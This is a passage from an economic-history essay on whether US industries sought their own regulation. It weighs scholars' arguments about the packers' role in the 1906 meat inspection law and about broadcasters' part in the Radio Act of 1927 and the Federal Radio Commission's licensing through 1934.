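Meatpacking fits part of this thesis. The six largest packers slaughtered less than half of the country's cattle, and the number of companies in the industry rose by 52 per cent between 1899 and 1909. Even Sinclair wrote that federal inspection was "established at the packers' request". But Kolko was more guarded about meat than about business in general, describing the inspection movement as "initiated as much by the large meat packers themselves as by anyone". The bill that became the 1906 Act came from Beveridge, and the packers then changed it.

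Kolko made a similar claim in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965). The railroads had tried to limit competition through pools, or agreements to divide up traffic, but the courts would not enforce them. Kolko argued that the railroads turned to the federal government for help, and that they did more to bring about federal regulation than the farmers and merchants who complained about them. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 only partly supports his argument. *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2019) describes the act as an awkward merger of a Senate bill that suited the railroads and a House bill that suited the shippers. The railroads' allies won a ban on secret discounts to powerful customers, and a commission with broad discretion instead of fixed rules for the courts to enforce. But Congress also banned pools, which the Senate bill's sponsor had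 wanted to allow.

In an essay for Econlib, Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, who write from a free-market position, attack Kolko's evidence. They checked his quotation from Albert Fink, who ran the railroads' pools. Kolko quotes Fink as telling Congress in 1882 that "the first step" should be to legalise the pools. In the transcript, Fink was discussing what Congress should do if voluntary efforts failed, and on the next page he said it was better for government not to interfere at that stage, "and perhaps not at any time". They also think Kolko mistook concessions for enthusiasm for regulation, because a businessman who expects a harsh law may propose a milder one.

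Bradley and Donway have also made at least one mistake. In *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* (2013), they accused Kolko of doctoring a quotation from another railroad man, J. J. Hill, but later withdrew the charge. The examples in their Econlib essay come from railroads and steel, so they do little to undermine his account of meat directly. Newman, who used the House hearings and the trade press as well as Kolko's book, describes much the same events in Chicago.

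### Who wanted the laws

Newman disagrees with Kolko mainly about what the packers were trying to do. He calls most of their campaign defensive lobbying and finds no point at which they actively lobbied for a government-enforced cartel. They were responding to foreign bans in the 1880s, to an expensive Senate bill in 1890, and to Beveridge in 1906. Each time, they tried to turn the threat into a law they could accept or even profit from.

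Whether the packers were on the defensive depends on what the 1906 Act is compared with. They certainly preferred it to Beveridge's bill, because it saved them the cost of inspection, but they might still have preferred to keep the 1891 law unchanged. There is some evidence that they liked the new Act better than the 1891 law too, which would mean they gained more than relief from a threat. Kolko found that before *The Jungle* they were already pressing the bureau to stop the shipment of condemned livestock to small slaughterhouses without inspectors. Newman himself concludes that they used the 1906 Act to drive out small competitors and raise prices. If he is right, the Act was a case of regulatory capture even though the packers did not begin the push for it.

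In *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, the economist Gary Libecap (1991) credits the 1891 Act to the packers' opponents and connects it with the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Local slaughterhouses were losing business to refrigerated beef, and farmers who sold livestock to the big packers feared their power. Libecap's account helps explain why Congress took an interest in meat. But if the local slaughterhouses hoped inspection would hold back the Chicago packers, they were wrong, because the government's inspection mark helped the big packers sell their meat. The case is a weak test of Stigler's theory, because Kolko's account of large firms and Libecap's account of small ones both describe organised interests using the state.

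Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”*, object that such accounts leave out disease. Libecap had found no evidence that a health threat at home was a main reason for the 1891 Act. Olmstead and Rhode reply that in December 1890 a House committee listed six animal diseases and parasites dangerous to people, and that veterinarians had been calling for inspection after slaughter for years. They agree that the loss of exports finally moved Congress to act. But they estimate that cattle tuberculosis, which people can catch, was killing at least 15,000 Americans a year around 1917.

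Meat inspection could have prevented only some of those deaths, because people caught the disease mainly from milk. Olmstead and Rhode's figures for slaughtered animals are more useful here. Between 1906 and 1916 federal inspectors held back 1.26 million cattle for tuberculosis, or 1.8 per cent of those slaughtered. They released most of these after workers had cut away the infected parts, but condemned 288,000, or about 0.4 per cent of those slaughtered. Buyers at a butcher's counter could not have detected the disease in the meat from many of these animals.

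Newman counters that thorough cooking kills the germs, and he cites a commission of doctors and veterinarians who thought several of the bureau's rules, including those on tuberculosis, were stricter than health required. This suggests that the rules went too far, but not that the danger was invented. Olmstead (2009), in *The First Line of Defense*, calls the bureau's failure to deal with trichinosis, one of the diseases behind the export bans, its main blunder. The bureau began to phase out its microscope tests for the disease in 1902.

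### Small packers after 1906

As with safety certification, any packer with a clean plant and healthy animals could in principle qualify under the 1906 Act. But the Department of Agriculture had only a limited sum to spend on inspectors each year, and it could decide that a plant was too small to "warrant the expense of an inspector". That plant then had to stop selling to other states. A clean small packer could therefore lose access to the national market for a reason unrelated to safety, much as under entry licensing.

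The *National Provisioner*, a trade journal, warned in 1906 that the Department of Agriculture now had the power to ruin small firms. Olmstead and Rhode, however, find little evidence that industry captured the Bureau of Animal Industry, which ran the inspections, before the Second World War. They think business leaders more often came to see the benefits of its rules. Even without capture, officials could have favoured large plants because one inspector could examine more animals there, and this would have hurt small packers just as much.

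Small packers who did get an inspector often had to rebuild. George McCarthy, a meatpacker, said in 1910 that they needed separate machines for jobs they had previously done on one. The Chicago firms had more advanced plants and fewer changes to make. Newman gives these figures for what followed:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Packers selling across state lines | 923 (1906) | 300 (1910) |
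| Armour & Co.'s profit as a share of its net worth | 6% (1906) | Over 9% (1910) |
| Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter | 60% (1908) | 69% (1919) |
| American meat exports | $115 million (1906) | $68 million (1914) |

Some of the 623 packers who disappeared as the number fell from 923 to 300 may have stayed in business, because the Act did not apply to a packer who sold only within his own state. This would help explain how Kolko could count 52 per cent more companies in 1909 than in 1899. These packers would still have lost their customers in other states, which would have helped the Chicago firms.

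The Chicago packers' share of inspected slaughter can also mislead, because when a small packer loses his inspector, his animals drop out of the total and the big firms' share rises even if they slaughter no more cattle. Armour's profits started from a bad year, because *The Jungle* had hurt sales in 1906, and the First World War later brought the company enormous orders from abroad. The industry estimated that the law added 3 to 5 cents a pound to the price of meat, or about a quarter of the total price, but packers had a reason to blame the government for high prices.

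It is even harder to separate the law's effects from economies of scale, the savings per animal that come from operating on a large scale. Newman thinks these savings, along with a wider range of products, were already driving out small slaughterers in the 1880s, before any federal inspection. Kolko thought that size brought no decisive savings in meatpacking. The larger the savings were, the more small packers would have failed after 1906 without the Act. The number of slaughtering and packing firms fell from 1,367 in 1889 to 1,080 in 1899, but that period included both the first inspection law and a severe depression, so the decline is not clear evidence of the law's effect. A better test, which Newman does not attempt, would compare small packers who came under federal inspection with similar ones who sold only within their own states.

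Any advantage the Chicago packers got from the Act did not last. Federal inspection continued, but their share of inspected slaughter fell from 69 per cent in 1919 to 58 per cent in 1929, slightly below its 1908 level. Refrigerated trucks had made it cheaper to slaughter animals near the farms, and grocery chains had begun to buy directly from small packers.

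## Broadcasters' requests for federal radio licensing, 1922 to 1927

Radio broadcasters asked for more than the big Chicago packers, who had asked for government inspectors but not for a limit on the number of packers. In November 1925 the broadcasters' trade association, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), called for an entry-licensing law, under which anyone who wanted to open a station would have to show that the public needed it. Congress enacted something close to this in February 1927, for reasons scholars still dispute.

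### Interference and the Radio Act of 1912

A radio station transmits on one frequency, and listeners tune to that frequency to hear it. If two stations within range use the same frequency, listeners hear a jumble or a whistle. Stations on the same frequency therefore have to be far apart. In 1922 a government conference recommended 150 miles between private stations with a range of only about 50 miles.

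Suppose two shops in one town open stations on the same frequency. Neither can reach its customers until one of them changes frequency, but each would rather the other changed, and a third shop could disrupt any agreement they reach. Some rule has to settle who uses which frequency. The law could require a licence that officials can refuse, but it could also give each frequency to the first station that used it or to the highest bidder.

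The Radio Act of 1912, the federal law of the time, made it a misdemeanour to transmit without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*. But Congress had passed the Act with radio telegraphy in mind, and it gave the secretary too little power to reject unworthy applicants. According to Goodman's *The Radio Act of 1927 as a Product of Progressivism*, anyone with a transmitter could get on the air by mailing the secretary a postcard, so in practice the Act worked more like registration than licensing.

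### The first three conferences, 1922 to 1924

Westinghouse, a maker of electrical equipment, opened what most historians count as the first commercial station in November 1920. By early 1922 there were about sixty, and the secretary of the radio amateurs' league had heard that some 500 applications were waiting, according to the amateur-radio history *Broadcast Boundaries*. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called a conference that opened in Washington on 27 February 1922.

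Hoover's best-known remark at the conference was that this was one of the few cases in which "the country is unanimous in its desire for more regulation", as reported in *Wanted*, an article in the magazine *Radio Broadcast* (Wilhelm, 1922). Because he referred to the country rather than the industry, the remark is only indirect evidence that broadcasters wanted rules. Wilhelm wrote the scene as a comic dialogue, with complaints about too many jazz hounds and canaries, and may have tidied Hoover's words.

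A Westinghouse representative's statement to Hoover is better evidence. According to Radio Broadcast (1922), the representative thought that only a limited number of stations could operate successfully, so their number might have to be capped. "Fifteen could probably cover the country", he said, when about four times as many were already on the air. He also explained that Westinghouse had gone into broadcasting to sell radio sets. *Broadcast Boundaries* makes the stronger claim that the telephone company AT&T was formally requesting a monopoly on broadcasting.

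None of the conference's thirteen official members represented a broadcasting company. They were mostly government officials, engineers and professors, along with a congressman and the president of the amateurs' league. The Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922) records that they wanted the secretary to control the establishment of new stations. Once all the frequencies in a region were taken, they wanted him to grant no more broadcasting licences there until he had cause to revoke an existing one.

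This was already a cap on numbers, but the rest of the report did little for large companies. It ranked government and public stations ahead of private ones and put "toll" stations, which sold airtime, last. It also recommended a complete ban on direct advertising. Congress passed no new radio law for nearly five years.

In the meantime Hoover tried to manage with voluntary agreements. At first nearly all stations had crowded onto two wavelengths, 360 and 400 metres. A second conference, which according to *First Band, Top Band* met on 20 March 1923, adopted the idea of giving each station its own wavelength as far as possible. A third, which Hoover called an "experiment in industrial self-government", met in October 1924 and made room for 30 more channels by widening the band of frequencies set aside for broadcasting, which helped newcomers as well as incumbents.

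The industry was divided over "superpower" stations, which would transmit at up to 50,000 watts when the usual limit was 1,000. At a congressional hearing that March, David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) said such stations would not interfere with other wavelengths. A spokesman for independent stations warned Congress that under a radio monopoly "only one kind of soap can be advertised". *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) quotes both men. Some participants pressed the October conference to abolish all limits on power, but it allowed only experiments.

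The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Recommendations for Regulation of Radio Adopted by the Third National Radio Conference* (1924) counted 196 stations owned by makers or sellers of radio equipment, 85 by educational institutions and 35 by churches. Hoover thought that broadcasting cost about $10 million a year in all and brought in no substantial income. Most station owners therefore had no broadcasting profits to protect. But interference could hurt a company that sold radios, and its owners might reasonably expect a scarce frequency to become valuable later.

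### What the broadcasters asked for in 1925

About 500 people attended the fourth conference, from 9 to 11 November 1925, including broadcasters, manufacturers, engineers, amateurs, members of Congress and delegates from listeners' associations. Hoover told them that 578 stations were sharing 89 wavelengths and that over 175 applicants were waiting, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926). He saw no alternative to abandoning a system that let anyone who could afford a transmitter broadcast.

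Much of the crowding came from the growth of large stations rather than from newcomers. The number of stations had risen by only about 8 per cent since September 1924, but the combined power of those using at least 500 watts had more than tripled in a year, from 67,500 watts to 236,500. A more powerful signal causes interference over a larger area, so stations sharing a wavelength have to be further apart. Hoover still thought listeners had gained from the higher power, because it made reception clearer.

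Hoover considered and rejected making stations share time on the air. A good station by then cost at least $150,000 to build and up to $100,000 a year to run, and most of the running cost was the same whether it broadcast one day a week or seven. But he warned the conference not to "freeze the present users of wave lengths permanently in their favored positions".

Paul Klugh, the NAB's executive chairman, then presented the association's resolutions. One called for licences to be granted on the basis of "convenience and necessity, combined with fitness and ability to serve", with "due consideration" for existing stations and the services they had established. The Secretary of Commerce would have full authority to decide, subject to appeal in the courts. A second resolution opposed specific rules on how stations announced their sponsors and any censorship of programmes except by public opinion.

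The conference recorded these resolutions without voting on them, but it adopted committee reports that were harder on newcomers. A committee that included Sarnoff agreed unanimously that there were too many stations, and recommended "that no new stations be licensed" until some had closed and the public interest called for more. The NAB's test would have let an applicant try to prove that his town needed a station, while the committee's freeze would have made him wait for existing stations to close.

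Another committee recommended five-year licences, with preference for the existing owner at renewal. It recognised that an owner with a long licence and few competitors would have "a right similar in value to a franchise", and it proposed an annual fee of $25 to $5,000. The fee would have returned some of that value to the public, though probably little of it in the case of a station that could afford to spend $100,000 a year.

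George Schubel, who ran a New York station, suggested that committees of station owners should advise Hoover on applications for new licences. That would have let incumbents help judge their future competitors. Sarnoff's committee opposed regional committees of any kind, because they would be hard to set up and might become political.

These printed proceedings are stronger evidence than anything in the meatpacking case, because they record the trade association's request for entry licensing in its own words. They are less clear about who first called for it. In his opening address, Hoover had proposed limiting the number of stations, and the government's advisers had done so in 1922, but so had Westinghouse.

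### The courts, the surge and the Act of 1927

Hoover had no legal power to do what the conference asked. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), an appeals court had ruled that he must issue a licence to anyone who met the requirements of the 1912 Act. He had continued to choose each station's wavelength and hours. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1926), a federal court in Illinois held that he could not do that either, because Congress had not empowered him to add his own conditions. The Attorney General's office soon agreed. Broadcasters were then free to choose their own frequency, power and hours.

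It is hard to tell from the surviving counts how many stations opened as a result.

| Date | Broadcasting stations | Applications waiting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1922 | About 60 | About 500 (a rumour) | *Broadcast Boundaries* |
| September 1923 | 563 | Not given | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| September 1924 | 533 | Not given | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| November 1925 | 578 | Over 175 | U.S. Department of Commerce |
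| 1926 | 536 | 425 | Goodman |

The economist Thomas Hazlett writes in *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90* that the new regulators soon forced 200 stations off the air, nearly a third of the total. That implies somewhat more than 600 stations in 1927, or at least 60 more than Goodman's count for 1926. The queue of applicants suggests that many others wanted to broadcast. The *New York Times* compared the sound almost anywhere on the dial to the whistle of a peanut stand.

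Hoover neither appealed against the *Zenith* ruling nor tried to arrange another voluntary agreement. In an influential 1990 article, which Moss and Fein summarise, Hazlett argued that Hoover deliberately let the airwaves fall into chaos to force Congress to act. Hoover did want a new law, but the government's lawyers had just agreed with the court, so he had little reason to expect an appeal to succeed.

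While Congress was still working on a bill, a state court found another way to deal with interference. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station* (1926), the owner of an established station sued a newer one that had moved close to its frequency. The judge held that the older station had acquired a right by using the frequency first, much as a settler could acquire land by farming it. He ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilocycles away.

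The House and Senate had each passed a radio bill by the end of 1926, but they could not agree on who should regulate broadcasting. In the meantime, they passed a joint resolution denying that anyone could own a frequency. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927. It created a Federal Radio Commission, which could grant licences for up to three years and set each station's frequency, power and hours. The commission had to consider whether a licence would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" before granting it. Rejected applicants could appeal to a court.

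The Radio Act of 1927 gave broadcasters most of what they had asked for in 1925. The NAB, AT&T and General Electric had all publicly endorsed legislation. But Congress gave the licensing power to a commission instead of the secretary of commerce, and limited licenses to three years instead of the five the conference had recommended. The Act also banned common ownership of radio and wire systems, a clause aimed at AT&T. Clarence Dill, the Democratic senator from Washington and one of the bill's two main sponsors, said that Hoover had used the words "convenience and necessity" at the conferences and that they came from railroad and utility law. In the 1925 proceedings, however, the words appear in the NAB's resolution and not in Hoover's opening address.

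### Why Congress chose licences

The economist Ronald Coase, who later won the Nobel Prize, argued in 1959 that Congress had made a mistake. Almost everything in an economy is scarce, he said, so the shortage of frequencies that officials cited did not show that radio needed regulation. Two people cannot use the same field as a wheat farm and a car park, but the law resolves this without a commission to license farmers. It gives the field an owner, who can sell it to whoever values it most.

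Coase thought the government should have divided up the frequencies and auctioned them. A newspaper that could earn $80,000 a year from a frequency would outbid a shop that could earn $50,000, so no official would have to decide which station the public needed. According to Hazlett, regulators once asked Coase whether the idea was a joke. The government began to auction frequencies for wireless services in 1994.

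Coase's history is weaker than his economics. He inferred the lawmakers' reasoning from what officials said about interference, and his most striking quotation came from a Supreme Court opinion of 1943, sixteen years after the Act. Hazlett showed in 1990 that Congress had known about property rights and rejected them. Moss and Fein agree on that point and add as evidence that in January 1926, before the *Oak Leaves* ruling, Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska was promoting a bill to force any claims of ownership into the open so that Congress could deal with them.

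Hazlett concluded that established stations and politicians both gained from licences. The stations would face fewer new competitors, and the politicians would gain influence over a powerful medium, which they could not have had if broadcasters owned their frequencies. He based this on the stations' support for a public-interest test, the resolution that cancelled private claims, and the system the Commerce Department had run before 1926. The department had respected the rights of whoever came first, and when an owner sold his station, it usually let the buyer take over the licence. In Hazlett's view, this had kept order well enough for radio to flourish.

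The NAB's resolution is strong evidence for the part of this account about broadcasters, and there is some evidence for the part about politicians. Dill told the *New York Times* that the public-interest standard would let the commission limit advertising, prohibit programmes it thought harmful, and refuse to renew the licences of stations that disobeyed. Senator Coleman Blease of South Carolina proposed a ban on discussing evolution on the air, but Dill and others defeated it.

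It is harder to explain why incumbents would prefer a licence to ownership. Under a rule like the one in *Oak Leaves*, an old station would have received a permanent right it could sell, instead of a licence that might lapse after three years. The rule would also have kept out many newcomers. The broadcasting band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, so with gaps of 50 kilocycles only 20 stations could have operated at the same time in one city, and Chicago already had more than 40.

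Hazlett argues that ownership would have let newcomers claim unused frequencies, whereas a commission could keep them out. Every broadcasting channel was in use by 1925, so newcomers could have claimed frequencies only outside the existing band. His argument therefore depends on whether incumbents expected regulators to refuse to widen the band. The 1925 conference had opposed widening it, but gave reasons unrelated to competition. The extra frequencies would have been taken from amateurs, and millions of radios could not have received them.

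*Oak Leaves* probably mattered less than the dispute suggests. The economist Charlotte Twight notes that Congress had begun moving towards a law months before the ruling. The NAB had made its request even earlier. Hugh Aitken, a historian more sympathetic to Hazlett, concedes that a single state court decision is a narrow basis for the argument, but notes that people in radio discussed it widely and that it could have become a precedent for the whole industry.

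Moss and Fein argue from the hearings and debates that Congress rejected private ownership of the airwaves because it feared that a few companies would buy them up and control public opinion. In January 1926 Senator James Couzens of Michigan questioned the Commerce Department's solicitor about the department's practice of letting licences pass to whoever bought a station. Couzens worried that one company could monopolise Chicago by buying its stations one after another, and he objected to "creating a franchise value for the privilege to broadcast". Luther Johnson, a Texas congressman, said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, others could start new ones, but there was no room for an unlimited number of new radio stations.

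Moss and Fein argue that Coase was wrong to treat a frequency like a piece of land, and compare it with a vote instead. If people could sell their votes, the votes would go to those willing to pay most, but few would call the result democratic. Moss and Fein also cite a clause that barred foreigners from holding licences. They argue that incumbents were unlikely to have asked for this clause, because it reduced the number of people who could buy their stations. But the clause also kept out foreign competitors, which weakens the argument.

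Some of the speeches are poor evidence about the people who passed the Act, because the members who warned most strongly about monopoly often thought the Act too weak. Johnson opposed the House bill for that reason. Senator Key Pittman of Nevada complained that the final version had weakened the Senate's language on monopoly, and he and Congressman Ewin Davis of Tennessee suspected RCA of plotting to control radio. Dill and his fellow sponsor, Congressman Wallace White of Maine, shared many of these fears, according to Goodman, but were more willing to trust Hoover and the new commission. Congress also did not explain why it could not have sold the frequencies and limited how many each company could own. Moss and Fein admit that its members never fully explained why antitrust law would not be enough.

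Hoover consistently opposed private ownership of the airwaves. He later recalled, in American Heritage's *Radio Gets Policeman*, that he had called the 1922 conference to prevent a monopoly "of enormous financial value". That recollection may have been self-serving, but he had said much the same in 1924, two years before *Oak Leaves* and also before the NAB's resolution. He told Congress then that the airwaves should stay in public hands and that broadcasters should have only temporary permits.

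Moss and Fein accept that incumbents gained from the Act and that self-interest may have played a part in it. But they deny that the commission's later preference for commercial stations shows a bargain with Congress. Even without such a bargain, a regulator who feared political propaganda would have had reason to prefer stations that broadcast mostly light entertainment.

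## How the Federal Radio Commission gave out licences, 1927 to 1934

The new Federal Radio Commission first met on 15 March 1927. It had very little money and worked from rooms Hoover lent it at the Department of Commerce. According to the Federal Radio Commission's *Annual Report* (1927), 732 stations, about 150 more than Hoover had counted in November 1925, were then sharing 89 wavelengths. Several hundred other people wanted to open stations. In April, Henry Bellows, one of the five commissioners, said the commission could tell them only that it saw "no present hope" for them.

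### Ranking stations by the public interest

Congress had not defined "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and it had forbidden the commission to censor programmes. Bellows asked how the commission could weigh grand opera against religious services, or jazz against "lectures on the diseases of hogs".

The commission's method became known as the comparative hearing. When two competent stations in a city wanted the same frequency, officials had to rank them because only one could have it. Between July 1927 and March 1928 the commission held 51 hearings for stations that wanted a better frequency, more power or longer hours. According to its *Second Annual Report* (1928), the commission notified every other station on the frequency, and in most cases at least one came to object. The rivals then had to give evidence of their past service and of the programmes they could offer.

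Only an incumbent could have a record of past service, so newcomers started at a disadvantage even if the officials were impartial. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, writes that the winner got a free licence in exchange for a promise to serve the public. He says comparative hearings were the only way to get a wireless licence until the 1980s and continued in broadcasting into the 1990s.

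### The width of the broadcast band

The number of stations depended first on how many frequencies they could use. At public hearings from 29 March to 1 April 1927, the commission asked whether it should widen the broadcast band beyond 550 to 1,500 kilocycles. It reported "united opposition" to the idea from radio's engineers, scientists and businesses. The witnesses included the NAB, Westinghouse, AT&T and RCA's new network, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), which supplied the same programmes to stations in many cities. The commission also met strong opposition to reducing the gap between channels from 10 kilocycles to 7.

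The commission kept the existing broadcast band and the 10-kilocycle gap between channels. That gave it 96 channels, six of which it reserved for Canada. A 7-kilocycle gap would have made room for 136. These decisions fit Hazlett's theory that incumbents preferred a commission because it could keep newcomers off unused frequencies. But the commission also had good technical reasons for them. Other radio services already crowded the frequencies on either side of the band, and European broadcasters also used a 10-kilocycle gap.

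At first the commission closed few stations, although its minutes for 21 May 1927 record that no plan could end the interference without eliminating at least 400. Commissioner Eugene Sykes told a House committee that refusing even 150 or 200 licences would have provoked enough lawsuits to tie up most of the band. *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*, a study of the commission's early politics, quotes his testimony. The commission instead moved stations from crowded frequencies to emptier ones, and renewed their licences for a month or two at a time.

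### The Davis Amendment

Members of Congress from the South and West accused the commission of favouring large eastern stations. When the commission's authority came up for renewal in early 1928, Congressman Ewin Davis of Tennessee, who distrusted RCA, added a clause to the renewal bill. It required the commission to divide licences, frequencies, broadcasting hours and power equally among five zones of the country, and then among the states in each zone by population.

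The commission's figures for June 1928 show why southerners were angry:

| Zone | Population | Stations | Total power (watts) | Watts per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (Northeast) | 27.4 million | 128 | 228,135 | 8.3 |
| Second (Pennsylvania to Michigan) | 28.1 million | 112 | 109,990 | 3.9 |
| Third (South) | 28.1 million | 116 | 59,535 | 2.1 |
| Fourth (Midwest) | 26.8 million | 206 | 162,805 | 6.1 |
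| Fifth (West) | 11.3 million | 134 | 67,145 | 6.0 |

The Northeast had about four times as much broadcasting power per person as the South. The commission replied that the South had started with few stations and had submitted fewer applications than other zones. It also pointed out that an equal division would not produce equal service. The western zone was nearly 14 times the size of the northeastern one, so an equal share of stations would leave far more of it out of range.

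The large companies opposed the amendment. RCA's David Sarnoff said its technical provisions would help neither listeners nor stations, and the NAB lobbied against it. Commissioner Orestes Caldwell said it would "wreck our present wonderful radio broadcasting structure". Congress still passed the bill by a large margin, and it became law on 28 March 1928. Congress also set every commissioner's term to expire the following February.

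### General Order 32

Before sharing out the stations, the commission had to decide how many could stay on the air. In General Order 32, on 25 May 1928, it listed 164 stations that it doubted were worth keeping and required them to show that they served the public interest. Of these, 91 were in the Midwest, which was crowded with stations, and none were in the South. About 110 appeared at the hearings in Washington that July, and around 14 more sent written evidence.

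The commission left 81 of the 164 alone, reduced the power of 12, put four on probation and let five survive by merging with other stations. The remaining 62 closed. The commission ruled against only 26 of these, while four gave up their licences and 32 never made a case. Some of the 32 may have been barely on the air, and others perhaps could not afford the trip.

The commission also stopped licensing 13 portable stations, which caused interference wherever they went. By the autumn roughly 620 stations remained, about 110 fewer than in March 1927, and some of the stations that closed had done so voluntarily. Hazlett's figure of 200 stations forced off the air therefore looks too high, unless it includes later years.

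### General Order 40 and the clear channels

A station's signal can interfere with others on the same frequency far beyond the area where it can be heard clearly, especially at night, when signals travel further. Farmers far from any city therefore needed a powerful station that had its frequency to itself. In General Order 40, on 30 August 1928, the commission turned 40 of the 90 American frequencies into clear channels, eight for each zone, and reserved each one at night for a single such station. Most of the other frequencies went to stations that shared them and could use no more than 1,000 watts. A clear-channel station could use 25,000 watts, or 50,000 as an experiment. The chairman, Ira Robinson, wanted a limit of 10,000 watts and voted against the plan.

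A group of radio engineers had proposed a more drastic plan, with 50 clear channels and room for at most 340 stations, about half the existing number. The plan would have given the strongest stations even less competition, but the NAB opposed it and proposed changing as little as possible. It feared the closures, presumably because many of its smaller members expected to lose their licences.

The new arrangement benefited the networks. By one count, 21 of 24 clear-channel stations were network affiliates, though the exact share is uncertain because the count covers fewer stations than there were clear channels. Louis Caldwell, the commission's general counsel, had warned his colleagues in August that "all the so-called trust stations receive the very best treatment", while big independent stations in the Midwest had to divide their hours. Caldwell was not neutral either, since he had represented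 the *Chicago Tribune*, which owned a station, at the 1927 hearings.

The commission denied that it had ever favoured a station for belonging to a network. It said it chose stations for their record, popularity and equipment, and that many joined a network only after receiving a good frequency. WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin, for example, joined a network soon after the commission raised its power from 250 watts to 1,000 so that President Coolidge would have good reception at his summer home. If this was common, the figure of 21 out of 24 partly reflects the networks recruiting stations that were already powerful.

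The commission also tried to limit the networks. If ten clear-channel stations broadcast the same NBC concert, a distant listener gains little from hearing all ten. In September 1928 the commission ordered that stations carrying the same network programme on clear channels be at least 300 miles apart, except for one hour each evening. It postponed the order after what it called a "storm of protest" from listeners.

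### The decline of educational stations

Educational stations fared much worse. *Radio Channels for College Stations* (1931), published in the campaigning bulletin *Education by Radio*, reported that their number had fallen 45 per cent, from 105 in 1926 to 58. The total number of stations had fallen by only about 15 per cent between early 1927 and late 1928. The commission was probably not responsible for all of the difference, because the bulletin's count began before the commission existed and some colleges may have run out of money.

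The bulletin blamed the way the commission applied the Davis Amendment, which Congress had passed to restrain the large stations. The commission often refused licences to small stations because their state or zone had used up its quota, yet it let a station go from 5,000 watts to 50,000 without counting the increase against the quota.

The commission's idea of the public interest also worked against stations with a specialised audience. In its 1929 statement in the Great Lakes Broadcasting case (reprinted in Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting*), it said that a station should offer something to every substantial group of listeners: music, religion, education, news and market reports. It wrote that "There is not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought". It called stations that existed to promote a cause "propaganda stations" and said they would have to accept worse frequencies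 or shorter hours. The commission conceded that the same reasoning might apply to advertising, but made an exception because advertising paid for everything else.

Officials who applied this policy honestly would still have favoured commercial stations, which had the money for varied programmes and the best transmitters. A college that broadcast lectures to farmers was likely to rank below a department store with a dance orchestra, even if no other station gave the lectures.

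### Whether the large stations captured the commission

In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) but re-enacted the whole of the Radio Act of 1927. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, treats the re-enactment as evidence of what Congress had intended from the start. He argues that it supports his theory of incumbents' rents and contradicts the accounts by Coase and by Moss and Fein. His reasoning is presumably that legislators who disliked the law's results would have changed it after seven years.

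The history of licence fees gives him some support. In 1929 the commission proposed a fee based on a station's power and hours, which would have returned some of the rent to the public. The House passed a fee bill in 1932, but Congress never enacted it, so the incumbents kept that rent. However, the proposal is hard to reconcile with the view that the large stations controlled the commission, since they would have paid the most.

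Re-enactment is also weak evidence of intent. Legislators may leave a law alone because it works well enough or because they have more urgent business, and in 1934 the country was in a deep depression. The 1934 Act also kept the Davis Amendment, which Congress did not repeal until 1936. If re-enacting a rule meant approving of it, Congress approved of an amendment that RCA and the NAB had fought. According to *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*, the commission had stopped enforcing the amendment in 1932, so Hazlett could reply that it no longer mattered much.

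When the commission enforced the quotas, some established stations lost their frequencies. An Indiana station applied for the frequency of two Chicago stations, WIBO and WPCC. The commission granted the application because Illinois had more than its share of stations, although the D.C. Circuit noted in 1932 that the Chicago stations already served people in the applicant's area. The Supreme Court upheld the commission's decision in 1933, in an opinion reprinted in NAB Reports, the trade association's newsletter. Courts did not treat the quotas as absolute, however. In *Reading Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Radio Commission*, the judges said that the commission should not equalise the zones by "unnecessarily injuring" established stations that served their listeners well.

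The engineers' case for fewer, stronger stations is the best alternative to the capture explanation. Their advice was not independent of the industry, since Alfred Goldsmith was both president of the Institute of Radio Engineers and RCA's chief broadcast engineer. But John Dellinger of the government's Bureau of Standards supported the same approach, and anyone with a receiver could check whether the whistles from interference had stopped. Radio Broadcast magazine welcomed the plan for the prospect of clear reception, and said that a member of its own staff had proposed almost the same thing long before.

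There were sound engineering reasons for clear channels, but they did not determine which stations should have them. A university or a labour federation with a good transmitter could have reached the same distant farms. The charge of capture is therefore more plausible for the choice of stations than for the channels themselves, which helped rural listeners. The evidence shows that commercial stations gained from that choice, but there is much less evidence on whether they controlled it.

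### FM radio

Later newcomers faced the same obstacle. In *Yankee Network v. Federal Communications Com'n* (1939), the D.C. Circuit noted the FCC's admission that it had to consider how a new licence would affect existing stations. A qualified applicant could therefore face objections over harm to an existing station's business as well as over interference.

FM, a broadcasting method invented in the 1930s, suffers less from static than the older AM, but it needed frequencies outside the existing band. Its supporters had to wait until 1940, when the FCC set aside 40 channels. In 1945 the FCC moved FM to higher frequencies that existing FM sets could not receive, so stations had to build up an audience again.

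Hazlett (2024), in *Abolish the FCC*, calls the regulatory system a "cartelization device" and says it held FM back for decades. He offers no evidence in this short article that AM broadcasters caused the delay, and the Second World War and the price of new sets would have slowed FM in any case. But an FM station could not open until officials had assigned it a frequency, while the AM stations already had theirs. Radio with more of a public-service purpose, which had declined so much by 1931, revived only after the FM band opened.

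## Airline route certificates under the Civil Aeronautics Board, 1938 to 1978

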